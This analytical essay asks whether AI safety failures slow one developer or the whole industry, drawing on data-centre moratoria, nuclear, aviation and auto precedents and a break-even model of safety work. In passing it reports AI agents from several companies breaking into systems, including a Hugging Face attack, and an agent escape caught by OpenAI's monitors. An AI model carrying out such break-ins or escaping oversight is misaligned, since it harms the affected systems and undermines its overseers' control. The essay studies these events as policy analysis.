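Texas has about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due to open by 2030, so its policy matters more than any town's. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving new connections for large data centres in August 2026 while it audited them. In September the state's environmental regulator stopped issuing permits for data centres on the orders of Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had previously welcomed the industry.

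After the permit pause began, the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits, and officials then shut down the automatic system responsible. The pause was short, and the regulator resumed its reviews on 17 November, two weeks after Abbott lost to Hinojosa. She has promised a new moratorium from 19 January until the legislature passes protections. At the start of December, ERCOT's pause was still in force. Its audit was due by 10 December, and the state's utility regulator planned to meet on 17 December.

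On 14 July, before Texas acted, New York Governor Kathy Hochul barred the largest AI data centres from receiving permits until they pass an environmental and economic review, under an order that lasts until July 2027 (EC&M, *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation*, 2026). Oregon has also paused some permits. In most states, at least one city or county had moved to pause construction by August, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026).

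### How much computing capacity opponents have delayed

Counts of blocked or delayed projects make the opposition look strong. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, tracks local campaigns through news reports, legal filings and social media. It estimated that opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between March and June 2025, compared with $64 billion in about the previous ten months, according to WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). In the first quarter of 2026 it counted 75 blocked or delayed projects, about as many as in all of 2025.

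These totals overstate the loss of computing power. Developers have announced 300 gigawatts (GW) of American capacity for 2027–2030, but the consultancy Rystad Energy expects them to build only 121 GW of it in that time. Developers might therefore never have built some of the blocked projects anyway, and they may build others elsewhere.

The research firm SemiAnalysis compared each moratorium with the permits and schedules of individual projects to estimate the delay. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026), it found that more than 300 local moratoria covered about 20 GW of planned capacity but had delayed only about 1.5 GW. New York's pause delayed another 0.8 GW. SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW to open in 2027, so the total delay of 2.3 GW equals about three weeks of that year's additions.

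Most moratoria only stop a local government from accepting new applications. They don't affect projects that already have approval, and a short moratorium may expire before a later project needs approval. Michigan had 45 moratoria that affected almost no planned capacity. Brownsville, Texas, had removed the site of a planned SpaceX data centre from its city limits, so its moratorium did not apply there.

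SemiAnalysis left out the Texas permit pause. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates the effect of a new pause.

| Scenario | Capacity delayed |
|---|---|
| Texas does not impose a new permit pause | About 1 GW nationwide |
| New Texas pause until September 2027 | 1.5 to 3 GW |
| Pauses continue for another year | Over 10 GW |

Rystad Energy forecasts that American developers will add an average of about 36 GW a year in 2027 and 2028, so a delay of 3 GW would set them back about a month. If the pauses continued for another year, the country would have about 170 GW of data centres at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW. Making up the difference would take about three and a half months at the slower rate of building expected by then. That is longer than either of OpenAI's training pauses, but Rystad Energy expects most of the delayed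 capacity to open by the end of 2030.

The effect on capability progress would probably be smaller, because the capacity serves many purposes besides training frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic could outbid other customers for what remained. But according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, their gigawatt sites already face delays, and both have been looking for small projects of 20 to 30 megawatts. Small sites can serve customers, but they are less suited to the largest training runs, which need many chips working closely together.

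Ordinary construction problems still cause more delay than politics. Rystad Energy estimates that slow building will push nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027–28 past its planned year, and that only 16% of expected capacity still needs approval. It also thinks new rules on paying for the grid will matter more than moratoria in the long run. From January, Virginia will require new customers to commit for 14 years and provide collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or up to $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt campus. Those terms may deter speculators with no tenant but probably not leading AI developers, which might get connected more easily once speculators had left the queue.

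### Electricity bills, water and noise

Most opponents do not give unsafe AI as their reason. The August survey described by The Conversation asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Environmental harm came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%. Another 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and the industry. A Quinnipiac poll in March also found that the main reasons were electricity costs, water use and noise, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026).

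Support for a local data centre falls sharply if it would raise people's energy bills. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50.

Other objections are more local. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from xAI's data centre and a lack of public oversight. Ohio residents complained that officials had kept projects secret from them. Critics elsewhere say data centres create too few jobs to justify their tax breaks.

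The Annenberg survey offers the best evidence that opposition to data centres is partly separate from fear of AI. Between the spring and early summer of 2026, the share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, while their expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. Among heavy users of AI, 29% expected it to harm the country, compared with 54% of people who never used it. Yet the two groups opposed local data centres at similar rates, 60% and 64%.

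The Hugging Face attack could not have caused that 12-point rise, because Annenberg finished its interviews before the public knew whose agents were responsible. More safety work at OpenAI would not have lowered electricity bills either. In The Conversation's survey, 65% opposed local data centres and 13% mentioned distrust of AI. Even if perfect safety had won over everyone in that 13%, a majority would still have been opposed, at 57% if the 13% is a share of opponents or 52% if it is a share of all respondents.

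### How fear of AI can help local campaigns

Some people close to these campaigns think fear of AI matters more than the stated reasons suggest. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' "fear and an angst" about AI replacing them, as well as about energy prices. Voting against a data centre gives people a say over AI that they don't have when a company releases a model.

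CBS News found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. This does not prove that fear of AI causes the opposition, because disliking data centres could also turn people against AI. The finding is compatible with the Annenberg results, however, and a steady distrust of AI may have made people more willing to object once a developer proposed a site nearby or their bills rose.

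Much of that distrust concerns jobs, which AI might threaten even if it never caused a security breach. Still, some politicians have combined local complaints about data centres with calls to slow AI development. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan with a campaign centred on opposition to local data centres, and also called for a pause in AI development.

Data Center Watch now counts active opposition groups in 49 states. When Fukushima's reactors melted down, Germany's anti-nuclear movement was already organised and soon got the phase-out it wanted. If a serious AI accident happened, Americans who wanted to stop AI would likewise find local campaigns that already knew how to delay a data centre.

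## Why some failures stop one company and others stop an industry

Local limits on data centres affect every AI developer that wants to build in the area, even if voters distrust only one of them. By contrast, when regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX, Airbus kept delivering aircraft. The table compares how much of its industry each of the main failures affected.

| Failure | What stopped | For how long | Did rivals gain? | Evidence that the failure was the cause |
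|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | New US operating licences; similar reactors at other companies | 11 to 17 months for licences | No | Strong for the licensing pause, weak for the end of orders |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Some new reactors in democracies; all reactors in Italy | Years; permanently in Italy | Fossil fuels probably did | Moderate |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Reactors in Japan and Germany; approvals in China | 19 months in China, years in Japan, permanently in Germany | Fossil fuels did | Strong for the timing, but Germany had planned a phase-out before |
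| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | One aircraft model | 20 months in the United States | Airbus won orders but delivered few extra jets | Strong for the grounding, weaker for later models |
| Uber, 2018 | Uber's road tests; two rivals' tests briefly | Nine months at Uber | Waymo carried on | Strong for the halt, weak for the unit's sale |
| Cruise, 2023 | Cruise's driverless service | Never resumed | Waymo probably did | Strong for the suspension, moderate for the closure |
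| Jesse Gelsinger's death, 1999 | The institute's human research; some trials elsewhere | Permanently at the institute | No | Strong for the holds, weak for a lost decade |
| Leukaemia in the French trial, 2002 | US trials using retroviruses in blood stem cells | About three months | Other vectors did later | Strong |
| Grok's images, 2026 | Grok in three countries | Five days to three weeks | No clear sign | Strong for the blocks, none for slower training |
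| Break-in by OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Some of OpenAI's training | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | No clear sign | Fairly strong for the pause, weak for the frontier |

The evidence is usually best for why an immediate halt happened, because regulators and companies give their reasons when they order one. It is weaker for the causes of what happened years later, when recessions, competitors and technical problems had also played a part. The list leaves out accidents with no lasting consequences, since few people remember them, so it makes failures look more disruptive than they usually are. Ten cases are too few to measure how much each possible explanation matters, but they are evidence against some of the simpler ones.

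### How far the fault extends

A halt often extends only to products or trials that could share the suspected fault. MCAS was Boeing's own software, so nobody had a reason to ground Airbus jets. After the French leukaemia cases, the FDA stopped only the American trials that used the same kind of virus in the same kind of cell. Gelsinger's death is the main exception, because it disrupted even studies that used no virus. The FDA had begun to doubt how well researchers supervised their trials, and poor supervision could occur at any institution.

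Rivals also suffer less if outsiders can see that they are safer. Waymo's test record was visibly better than Uber's, whereas gene therapists in 1999 had no successes to point to. Nuclear utilities graded each other's plants after Three Mile Island, but they kept the grades secret, so a well-run company could not use its grade to reassure the public.

A regulator with power over a whole industry can halt all of it, but won't necessarily do so. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences to any utility. The FAA could ground any American airliner but grounded only one model, and California's DMV suspended Cruise but not Waymo. The NRC used its wider power when it doubted its own rules, and it spent the pause rewriting them. The FAA also had reason to doubt how it approved new aircraft, but grounding every recent Boeing would have stranded passengers.

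### Customers with an alternative

A substitute can protect an industry if another company in that industry sells it, but endanger the industry if it comes from outside. Boeing lost business to another aircraft maker because airlines could order from Airbus. The whole nuclear industry lost business in Germany, which could burn coal instead.

Weak demand explains how long a slowdown lasts better than it explains how many companies are affected. Regulators resumed licensing reactors after Three Mile Island, but utilities had largely stopped ordering them before the accident. GM was already spending billions on Cruise for little return. Where customers still wanted the product, as with the 737 MAX and China's reactors, work resumed once regulators allowed it.

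Work abroad mainly kept a technology going elsewhere and did not rescue the industry at home. Germany closed its reactors while China built more, and South Korea's cheap reactor construction did not lead the United States to start ordering reactors again. Governments may be more protective of an industry they consider vital to national power, as Congress was when it exempted two versions of the MAX from a deadline it had set. But foreign regulators can also spread a halt, as happened when China and Europe grounded the MAX before the United States did.

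### Reputations that companies share

Economists explain the harm to innocent companies by what outsiders can observe. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) argues that a group's reputation matters only when people see its members' conduct imperfectly. Customers who knew each member's full record would not need to consider the group, and if they knew nothing about individuals, no member would gain by behaving well. With partial information, customers judge each member partly by what the others have done.

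Tirole models a customer who can give a supplier either a valuable task or a safer, less valuable one. If the supplier is honest, the customer gains H from the valuable task and h from the safer one. If it cheats, she gains only D or d. The valuable task is better with an honest supplier and worse with a cheat, so H > h > d > D. If p is the probability that the supplier is honest, she should choose the valuable task when

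p ≥ (d − D) / [(H − h) + (d − D)]

Suppose a buyer would lose nine times as much from a dishonest supplier as she would gain from an honest one. She must be at least 90% sure that a supplier is honest before hiring it. If she was 92% sure and a scandal at another company lowers that to 89%, this supplier loses the work without having done anything wrong. So when failures are very costly, companies can lose a lot of business after a small drop in trust in their industry.

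In Tirole's model, a temporary burst of cheating can also leave a group permanently distrusted. Suppliers who have cheated once have stained records and less reason to behave well afterwards. Customers cannot tell newcomers from older members, so they suspect the newcomers too, who then have little reason to be honest. Tirole developed the model mainly to explain corruption and presented this result as an example rather than a general law.

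Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett extended the idea to whole industries in 2002. They called an industry's shared good name a "reputation commons", by analogy with a pasture that any one farmer can ruin for the others. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* explains that governments and customers may punish a whole industry because they can't identify the guilty companies, or because one rule for everyone is easier to run. When the US government could not work out which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee to clean them up.

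Barnett and King tested the theory on American chemical companies. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The industry later set up a safety and public outreach programme called Responsible Care. Barnett and King collected 92 accidents from 1980 to 2000 that injured or killed someone, excluding Bhopal, and measured the abnormal stock returns of other companies with chemical operations over the five days after each accident.

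| Period | Average loss at other companies in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

By these estimates, the Bhopal disaster made investors treat later, much smaller accidents as bad news for the whole industry. The estimate for the years before Bhopal is unreliable, because only about 4% of the observations come from that period. The study's 30,751 share-price observations all relate to just 92 accidents, so they provide far less evidence than that many independent observations would.

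Responsible Care seems to have reassured investors without making its members much safer. Earlier research found that members cut pollution no faster than other companies. Accidents at member companies had smaller spillovers than accidents at other companies. Barnett and King attribute this to members explaining their risks before accidents and sharing information afterward. Membership did not protect a company from the spillovers of other companies' accidents.

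Joint programmes also attract companies that want the good name without doing the work. Lenox (2004) discusses this free riding, and the danger that membership appeals most to the worst performers, in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. Responsible Care began without outside inspectors. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, more successful programmes often use third parties to check that members comply.

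### Lead paint and diesel engines

Studies of toys and cars have measured what customers actually did, not just what investors expected. In 2007 the American consumer safety agency issued a wave of recalls of children's products, mostly because of lead in toys made in China. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, examined monthly sales of toys for infants and preschool children from 2005 to 2007. They compared Christmas sales of each type of toy from each manufacturer across the three years, using an equation that amounts to this:

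change in sales = change at makers with no recalls + effect of a recall of that type of toy + effect of the maker's other recalls

Makers with no recalls sold about 25% fewer toys at Christmas 2007 than at Christmas 2005. Sales of the recalled types fell by roughly another 30%, though this estimate is less certain. Manufacturers with recalls had no additional loss on their other types of toys. Freedman and colleagues also found large losses at companies without recalls in the version they published in 2012.

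The 25% figure has no close comparison group, so it would include the effect of anything else that reduced toy sales in 2007. Video-game sales rose by about 43% between 2006 and 2007 and book sales were flat, which suggests that families had not simply stopped spending. But parents may buy preschool toys for different reasons, and fashions in toys change quickly. The recalls probably caused much of the fall, but the study does not establish exactly how much.

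Toy buyers often failed to blame the right company. Mattel had 12 recalls in 2007, but its Christmas sales, adjusted for sales early in the year, fell by 18% from 2006, less than the market's 25%. Tomy had no recalls, but its sales fell by more than the average. Mattel sold many types of toys, so parents who avoided one type could buy another from Mattel, perhaps without knowing who made it. Tomy depended heavily on toy vehicles, and another company, RC2, had recalled 1.5 million Thomas the Tank Engine toys. RC2's sales of Thomas vehicles fell by 58.5%, and other companies' by 42.9%.

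Volkswagen's emissions scandal hurt other German carmakers. In September 2015, American regulators revealed that the company had programmed diesel cars to cut emissions during official tests but not on the road. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) compared changes at the other German carmakers with those at non-German carmakers, much as Galasso and Luo did with patents. They also used a model of how people choose cars to separate the effect of damaged trust on sales from other effects, such as Volkswagen customers switching to rivals.

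Bachmann and colleagues estimate that after the Volkswagen emissions scandal, buyers valued other German makers' cars at $2,057 less on average, enough to cut those makers' annual sales by about a third. Twitter and internet search data support the idea that people had begun to think less of German carmakers. An earlier version of the paper put the lost US sales at about 105,000 vehicles worth $5.2 billion, and found that a general move away from diesel had made the loss worse.

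That earlier estimate implies an average price of about $49,500 a car, so $2,057 is a loss of only about 4%. Buyers would have to be extremely sensitive to price for such a small change to cut sales by a third, so the estimate depends heavily on the model of how they choose. The suspicion also had some basis. In 2020 Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz cars, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it too had cheated on diesel emissions, without admitting liability.

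### When a disaster changes policy

Lost sales can slow an industry, but a moratorium requires a political decision. In the 1990s the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He called such disasters focusing events. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time.

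A focusing event gives people who already want a change a chance to win supporters. Environmental groups had long campaigned for stricter rules on oil tankers when the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year, after more than a decade of deadlock. Hurricane victims had no comparable lobby for prevention, and after hurricanes Congress mostly discussed relief.

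An accident can stop an industry without doing great harm if the technology is unfamiliar. According to research on risk that Barnett and King cite, a train crash may kill many people without alarming the public much, because people understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear waste site may cause far more alarm if it seems to warn of a catastrophe. This could explain why Three Mile Island, which killed nobody, had a larger political effect than many deadlier industrial accidents.

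In online discussions of which disasters would make governments restrict AI, writers on AI risk add several conditions to Birkland's. People must believe that AI caused the harm, and they must respond by wanting less AI rather than more. The disaster must come while governments still have time to act. Officials also need a workable policy with capable advocates, because after a shock they tend to choose whatever is already available and looks easy.

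Some of the most frightening disasters might not meet these conditions. Everyone would notice a pandemic, but the virus might carry no sign that its maker had used a chatbot. AI companies could also offer to help find a vaccine, and the public might then want them to move faster. A cyberattack would be easier to trace to AI, but governments might respond by buying AI systems for defence.

Disruption to daily life seems to matter more than technical sophistication. Few people outside the security field remember that hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours in 2015. In 2021 criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They did not damage the pipeline itself, but the company shut it down. Panic buying followed, and the White House soon got involved.

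### The sceptics' case

Some people who want to stop advanced AI think it would be foolish to wait for a warning shot. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligent AI, uses COVID-19 as an example. Experts could not rule out that a laboratory leak had started the pandemic. The supplement argues that this possibility alone should have been enough to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, yet such research continued largely unrestricted around the world.

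The cause of COVID-19 remained in dispute, so it is weaker evidence of how governments would respond to a disaster that AI had clearly caused. *If Anyone Builds It* also gives an example of a shock that did lead to drastic action. After the September 11 attacks, the United States invaded Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to overthrow its government. This supports the view that a policy must be ready before a disaster, but also suggests that the policy may have little to do with the disaster.

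The sceptics' best argument is that a warning shot would probably come from an AI much less capable than the ones they fear most, because people could still stop it. Its developer could argue that a smarter model would not have made the mistake, or that the real problem was a criminal user. Both explanations would favour more AI development. One campaigner for a pause also imagines an AI causing deaths at many hospitals, each of which at first blames something different, such as a power cut or faulty software.

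The events of 2026 partly support the sceptics. The Hugging Face attack was sudden and unexpected, and OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, yet the Trump administration responded with a voluntary accord and polls hardly moved. But the attack killed nobody and disrupted few people's lives, so it was a weak test of how governments would respond to a serious disaster. In August 2025, *If Anyone Builds It* described the world's response to earlier warnings as "a collective shrug". That description is less accurate after a year in which OpenAI and Anthropic paused training and members of Congress proposed laws that could halt it.

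Others think governments could act without a disaster. Politicians can usually ignore a danger that threatens only other people until the public demands action, but an AI that could kill everyone would threaten politicians too. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had exploded one. But those governments wanted to build the weapons first, so early alarm about AI could just as easily speed up a race.

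### Which way AI leans

Several conditions in late 2026 make a safety failure more likely to slow one company than the whole industry. Customers can switch between leading chatbots or agents fairly easily, demand is growing quickly, and Chinese developers would continue if American ones stopped. No American regulator has general power to halt training. When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, OpenAI kept selling its own. But the White House soon asked OpenAI to limit its next launch, even though Anthropic's jailbreak was not OpenAI's failure.

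Other conditions make an industry-wide slowdown more likely. The break-ins by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta suggest a shared weakness in how developers build and test agents. Customers and politicians cannot easily tell which company has the better safeguards. All developers also share the label "AI", much as toymakers that had not used lead paint shared the label "made in China" with those that had. Opponents of data centres are already organised locally, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act gives advocates of a general halt a bill to promote after a disaster.

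Outside checks could change how far a failure spreads. In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, and the White House accord also provides for an outside auditor. If these evaluators reported publicly and people trusted them, a careful developer could show that it did not share the fault that caused a rival's accident. It would then have a better chance of continuing, and a careless developer would bear more of the consequences of its own failures. If the evaluators reported only to the companies, outsiders would know little more than they do now.

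The size of the failure may matter most. Rival airlines tended to benefit from small air crashes and suffer from large ones, and AI developers may follow the same pattern. A break-in that harmed nobody would probably slow mainly the company responsible, as one did in 2026. If an AI agent clearly caused hundreds of deaths, officials would probably ask whether other companies' agents could do the same, and those companies would currently struggle to prove that theirs could not. The lack of a good substitute for AI might not prevent an industry-wide halt, but it would create pressure to end one.

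## Whether safety work preserves the pace of progress

A failure that stopped every AI developer for two years would delay progress far more than most safety work does, but such failures may be rare. Whether safety work saves time overall depends on how often halts happen, how long they last and how many it prevents. A simple calculation can combine these quantities, but it is an illustration rather than a published result, and several of its inputs are guesses.

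### The break-even point

Suppose AI progresses at a pace of 1 when nothing interrupts it and developers do no extra safety work. On average, failures halt the whole field r₀ times for every year that it runs, and each halt lasts D years. A year's worth of progress then takes 1 + r₀D years, so the average pace is

1 / (1 + r₀D)

Safety work slows the field by a share c while it is running, and cuts the rate of halts to r₁. The average pace becomes

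(1 − c) / (1 + r₁D)

Safety work preserves the pace if the second figure is larger than the first. This requires 1 − c to be larger than (1 + r₁D) / (1 + r₀D), which rearranges to

c < D(r₀ − r₁) / (1 + r₀D)

If a two-year halt would otherwise happen once in every ten years of running, and safety work halves that rate, then r₀ = 0.10, r₁ = 0.05 and D = 2. The limit is 0.10 / 1.20, or about 8%. Safety work would leave AI further ahead in the long run if it slowed developers by 5%, but further behind if it slowed them by 10%.

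Preventing short halts justifies much less. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. If safety work cut halts of that length from two a year to one, the limit would be about 3%, or ten days a year.

Both examples assume the whole field stops. If some developers continue, the best models keep improving during the halt, so preventing the halt saves less time. The table shows the most time safety work could take without slowing the frontier, assuming every developer spends that time.

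| Share of the frontier's pace lost during a halt | Limit with two-year halts | Limit with 11-day halts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| Half | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| A quarter | 1.9% | 0.7% |

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models pauses by a leading developer and a follower, suggests which row might apply. In the main version of the model, the follower starts six months behind but needs about 12 months to overtake a leader that pauses alone. A two-year pause by the leader would then delay the frontier by at most one year, so the limit would be about 4%. The model assumes the 12-month figure. If the follower needed only three months to overtake, the limit would be about 1%.

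### Which inputs are guesses

The cases are most informative about D. OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, the pause in American reactor licences lasted 11 to 17 months, and the American grounding of the 737 MAX lasted 20 months. But none of these stopped an entire industry worldwide, so even for D the evidence is indirect.

The rate of full halts, r₀, is a guess because nobody has halted the whole AI field. Four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT. If full halts came at random at a rate of 0.10 a year, the chance of seeing none in four years would be 67%. At 0.05 a year, it would be 82%. We therefore cannot tell from the record so far which rate is closer to the truth, let alone whether safety work has halved it.

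*The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that neither the U.S. Congress nor the states have given officials a general power to interrupt AI systems. Full halts look unlikely under current law, but a disaster could lead lawmakers to change it.

The number of halts that safety work prevents, r₀ − r₁, is even harder to estimate. OpenAI's tests after the July break-in are evidence about only one failure, and the company judged the results itself.

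The cost, c, is easier to study. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run its models. Even if a developer permanently needed 20% more computing power for everything, it would fall about a month behind and then improve as fast as before, rather than 20% more slowly. On the figures from Genewein and colleagues, effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so the delay would be log(1.2) / log(10) ≈ 0.08 years.

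Extra testing, by contrast, recurs with every model. Two more weeks in a 26-week development cycle would slow a company by about 7%. That is just below the limit for two-year halts of the whole field and well above the limit for 11-day halts. A company could avoid much of this slowdown by starting work on its next model during the tests.

The formula also leaves out what happens after a halt. Stricter rules may remain, as they did after Three Mile Island, which would make prevention more valuable. But researchers can develop better methods during a halt and make up some of the lost time afterwards.

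### How published models treat accidents

*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers must complete a series of steps to dominate a market. At each step they can take precautions, which cost money and slow them down, or skip them and risk a disaster. In a simplified version, a careless developer that moves 50% faster but loses everything in a third of races does no better on average than a careful one, since 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) builds on this model and assumes that a disaster or setback becomes more likely each time the winner skips precautions.

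Like the break-even calculation, these models compare a loss of speed with the risk of a setback. They differ mainly in who bears the setback. In the 2019 model, the risk falls only on the developer that skipped precautions, so a rival's accident does not harm a careful developer. After the Three Mile Island accident, however, careful utilities also lost time.

Policy can also affect speed in the same group of models. The 2021 paper finds that punishing every unsafe developer can make society worse off in some short races. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) finds that rewarding safe developers may make development faster and safer. This is close to the claim that safety work preserves progress, but the extra speed seems to come from the rewards, not from avoiding a backlash.

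Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleaker conclusion that warning shots would not slow a race between two players. In Tan's model, the first to deploy a very advanced AI gains V, the second gains nothing, and either player's system has a probability p of causing a catastrophe that costs each player L. Deploying first is worth (1 − p)V − pL on average, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −pL. Deploying first is therefore better by (1 − p)V, however large L is, so the catastrophe has no effect on the choice.

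A penalty that falls only on the player at fault does affect the choice. Tan finds that liability could remove the incentive to deploy a system with negative expected value, but the penalty would have to reach 2L, the total loss to both players. A lawsuit or a halt at one company works somewhat like such a penalty. An industry-wide halt is a weaker deterrent, because a company gains little from being careful if it expects a careless rival to cause a halt anyway.

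*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that fear of catastrophe can lead two states to pause out of self-interest. The paper assumes that safety reduces capability, and that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe while pausing carries none. In a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states, where a safe victory is worth 1, each state has an expected payoff of 0.5 if both pause, because each has an even chance of winning. If one state breaks the pause and is certain to win, its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. Pausing is therefore better for that state if C exceeds about 2.3.

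Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues mainly about what a player can expect from its rival. Restraint does not reduce the danger if the rival will deploy a dangerous system anyway, but it does if the rival would also pause. In that case, a warning shot that made leaders more afraid of a catastrophe could slow both sides. Roussel and colleagues also base their 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers, which they acknowledge are highly uncertain.

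Economists have also studied cases in which a halt is useful. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company and a regulator that do not know whether a technology is harmful. They learn partly by expanding its use and partly by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear. Earlier work by Acemoglu and Lensman covered only learning by waiting, and work by Gans covered only learning by doing. Expansion is irreversible in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, so going slowly now makes it possible to stop at a safer level if evidence of harm appears later. Under these assumptions, the best policy is a speed limit that changes as the regulator learns more.

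*Dark Speculation* (2025) discusses what would happen if officials greatly overestimated the probability or severity of a catastrophe and delayed AI as a result. This delay could happen without an accident, and safety work would prevent it only if it convinced officials that the danger was smaller than they thought.

None of these models seems to include a public backlash that stops careful and careless developers alike. The claim depends mostly on that mechanism, so the models support the claim only indirectly.

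### Objections to the claim

Safety work may not prevent the failures that cause a backlash. Genewein and colleagues cite research on "normal accidents", which finds that failures in complex systems often begin with an organisation's decisions rather than a single technical fault. And much of the hostility to AI concerns jobs and electricity bills. If safety work could not affect the causes of half of all full halts, and prevented half of the rest, the rate in the first example would fall only from 0.10 to 0.075, and the limit from about 8% to about 4%.

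Supporters can reply that good safety work also covers an organisation's decisions. For example, giving OpenAI's staff clear authority to stop the test that led to the Hugging Face attack would have taken very little time or money. This is a good argument for some precautions, but it doesn't show that every kind of safety work prevents at least as much delay as it causes.

Safety work may also cause halts by revealing problems, as it did when OpenAI's monitors detected the September escape. Two 11-day pauses a year would reduce the 8% limit to about 3% if the whole field stopped each time. With four such pauses a year, safety work would slow progress even if it used no resources.

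A flaw can hurt somebody even if nobody has noticed it, so pausing early may avoid a longer pause after the harm occurs. But some flaws would never have caused serious harm, and pausing for those loses time. Developers can reduce that loss by stopping only the affected work, as California's regulators did with Waymo's freeway driving.

Safety work slows the company that does it, but every developer benefits if the work prevents an industry-wide halt. Suppose five developers are equally likely to cause one. If only one of them halves its risk, the rate of halts falls from 0.10 to 0.09 a year. The work saves that company time overall only if it slows the company by less than about 1.7%. Safety work that slowed each developer by 5% would save time overall if all five did it, but a company that did it alone would lose time.

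This is a strong reason for common rules or mutual inspection, such as those American nuclear utilities adopted after Three Mile Island. A developer also has some private reasons to be careful. OpenAI's agents delayed OpenAI more than they delayed its rivals, and a company that stops for months may never regain its position, as happened to Cruise. These reasons are weakest for the rare disaster that would stop every developer, even though careful work would do the most to preserve the pace of progress there.

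A failure could also speed up AI progress. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, public fear in the United States led Congress to pass a large education law the next year and sharply increase the budget of the National Science Foundation. If an AI disaster similarly increased support for AI research, preventing it would slow progress.

But Sputnik was a rival's success, and the American space programme's own accidents had different effects. A Vanguard rocket exploded on the launch pad in December 1957, and the United States put its first satellite into orbit with another rocket eight weeks later. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test for Apollo 1. NASA launched no crew for more than 20 months while it redesigned the spacecraft, although it continued flights without crews and still reached the Moon in 1969. A race can therefore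 make a country reluctant to stop, but deaths can still lead to a long halt. A cyberattack by a Chinese AI would be more like Sputnik than an American company losing control of its own agents would be.

Growing dependence on AI could make long halts less likely in future. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and describes dependence and public support as difficult to reverse. Better algorithms could also make a halt harder to enforce. By the lowest estimate Barnett cites, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need about 400 in five years, which would be much easier to hide.

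If restraint becomes harder, safety work has fewer halts to prevent. If two-year halts occurred at a rate of 0.02 a year and safety work cut that rate to 0.01, the limit would be only about 2%. But dependence on AI could also make failures more harmful and so provoke a stronger reaction. Officials might then choose short halts limited to particular systems, as American regulators did with some of Boeing's MAX jets in 2024. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats losing the option of restraint as a danger. He recommends that governments preserve that option now, while most AI chips are in relatively few large data centres.

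### Whether preventing accidents removes useful warnings

The break-even calculation counts every halt as a loss, but someone who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity could count a long halt as a gain. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne develop this argument in *AI Survival Stories*. They describe four ways humanity might survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful AI has goals that do not lead it to destroy humanity, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. They think accidents are one of the likelier routes to a ban.

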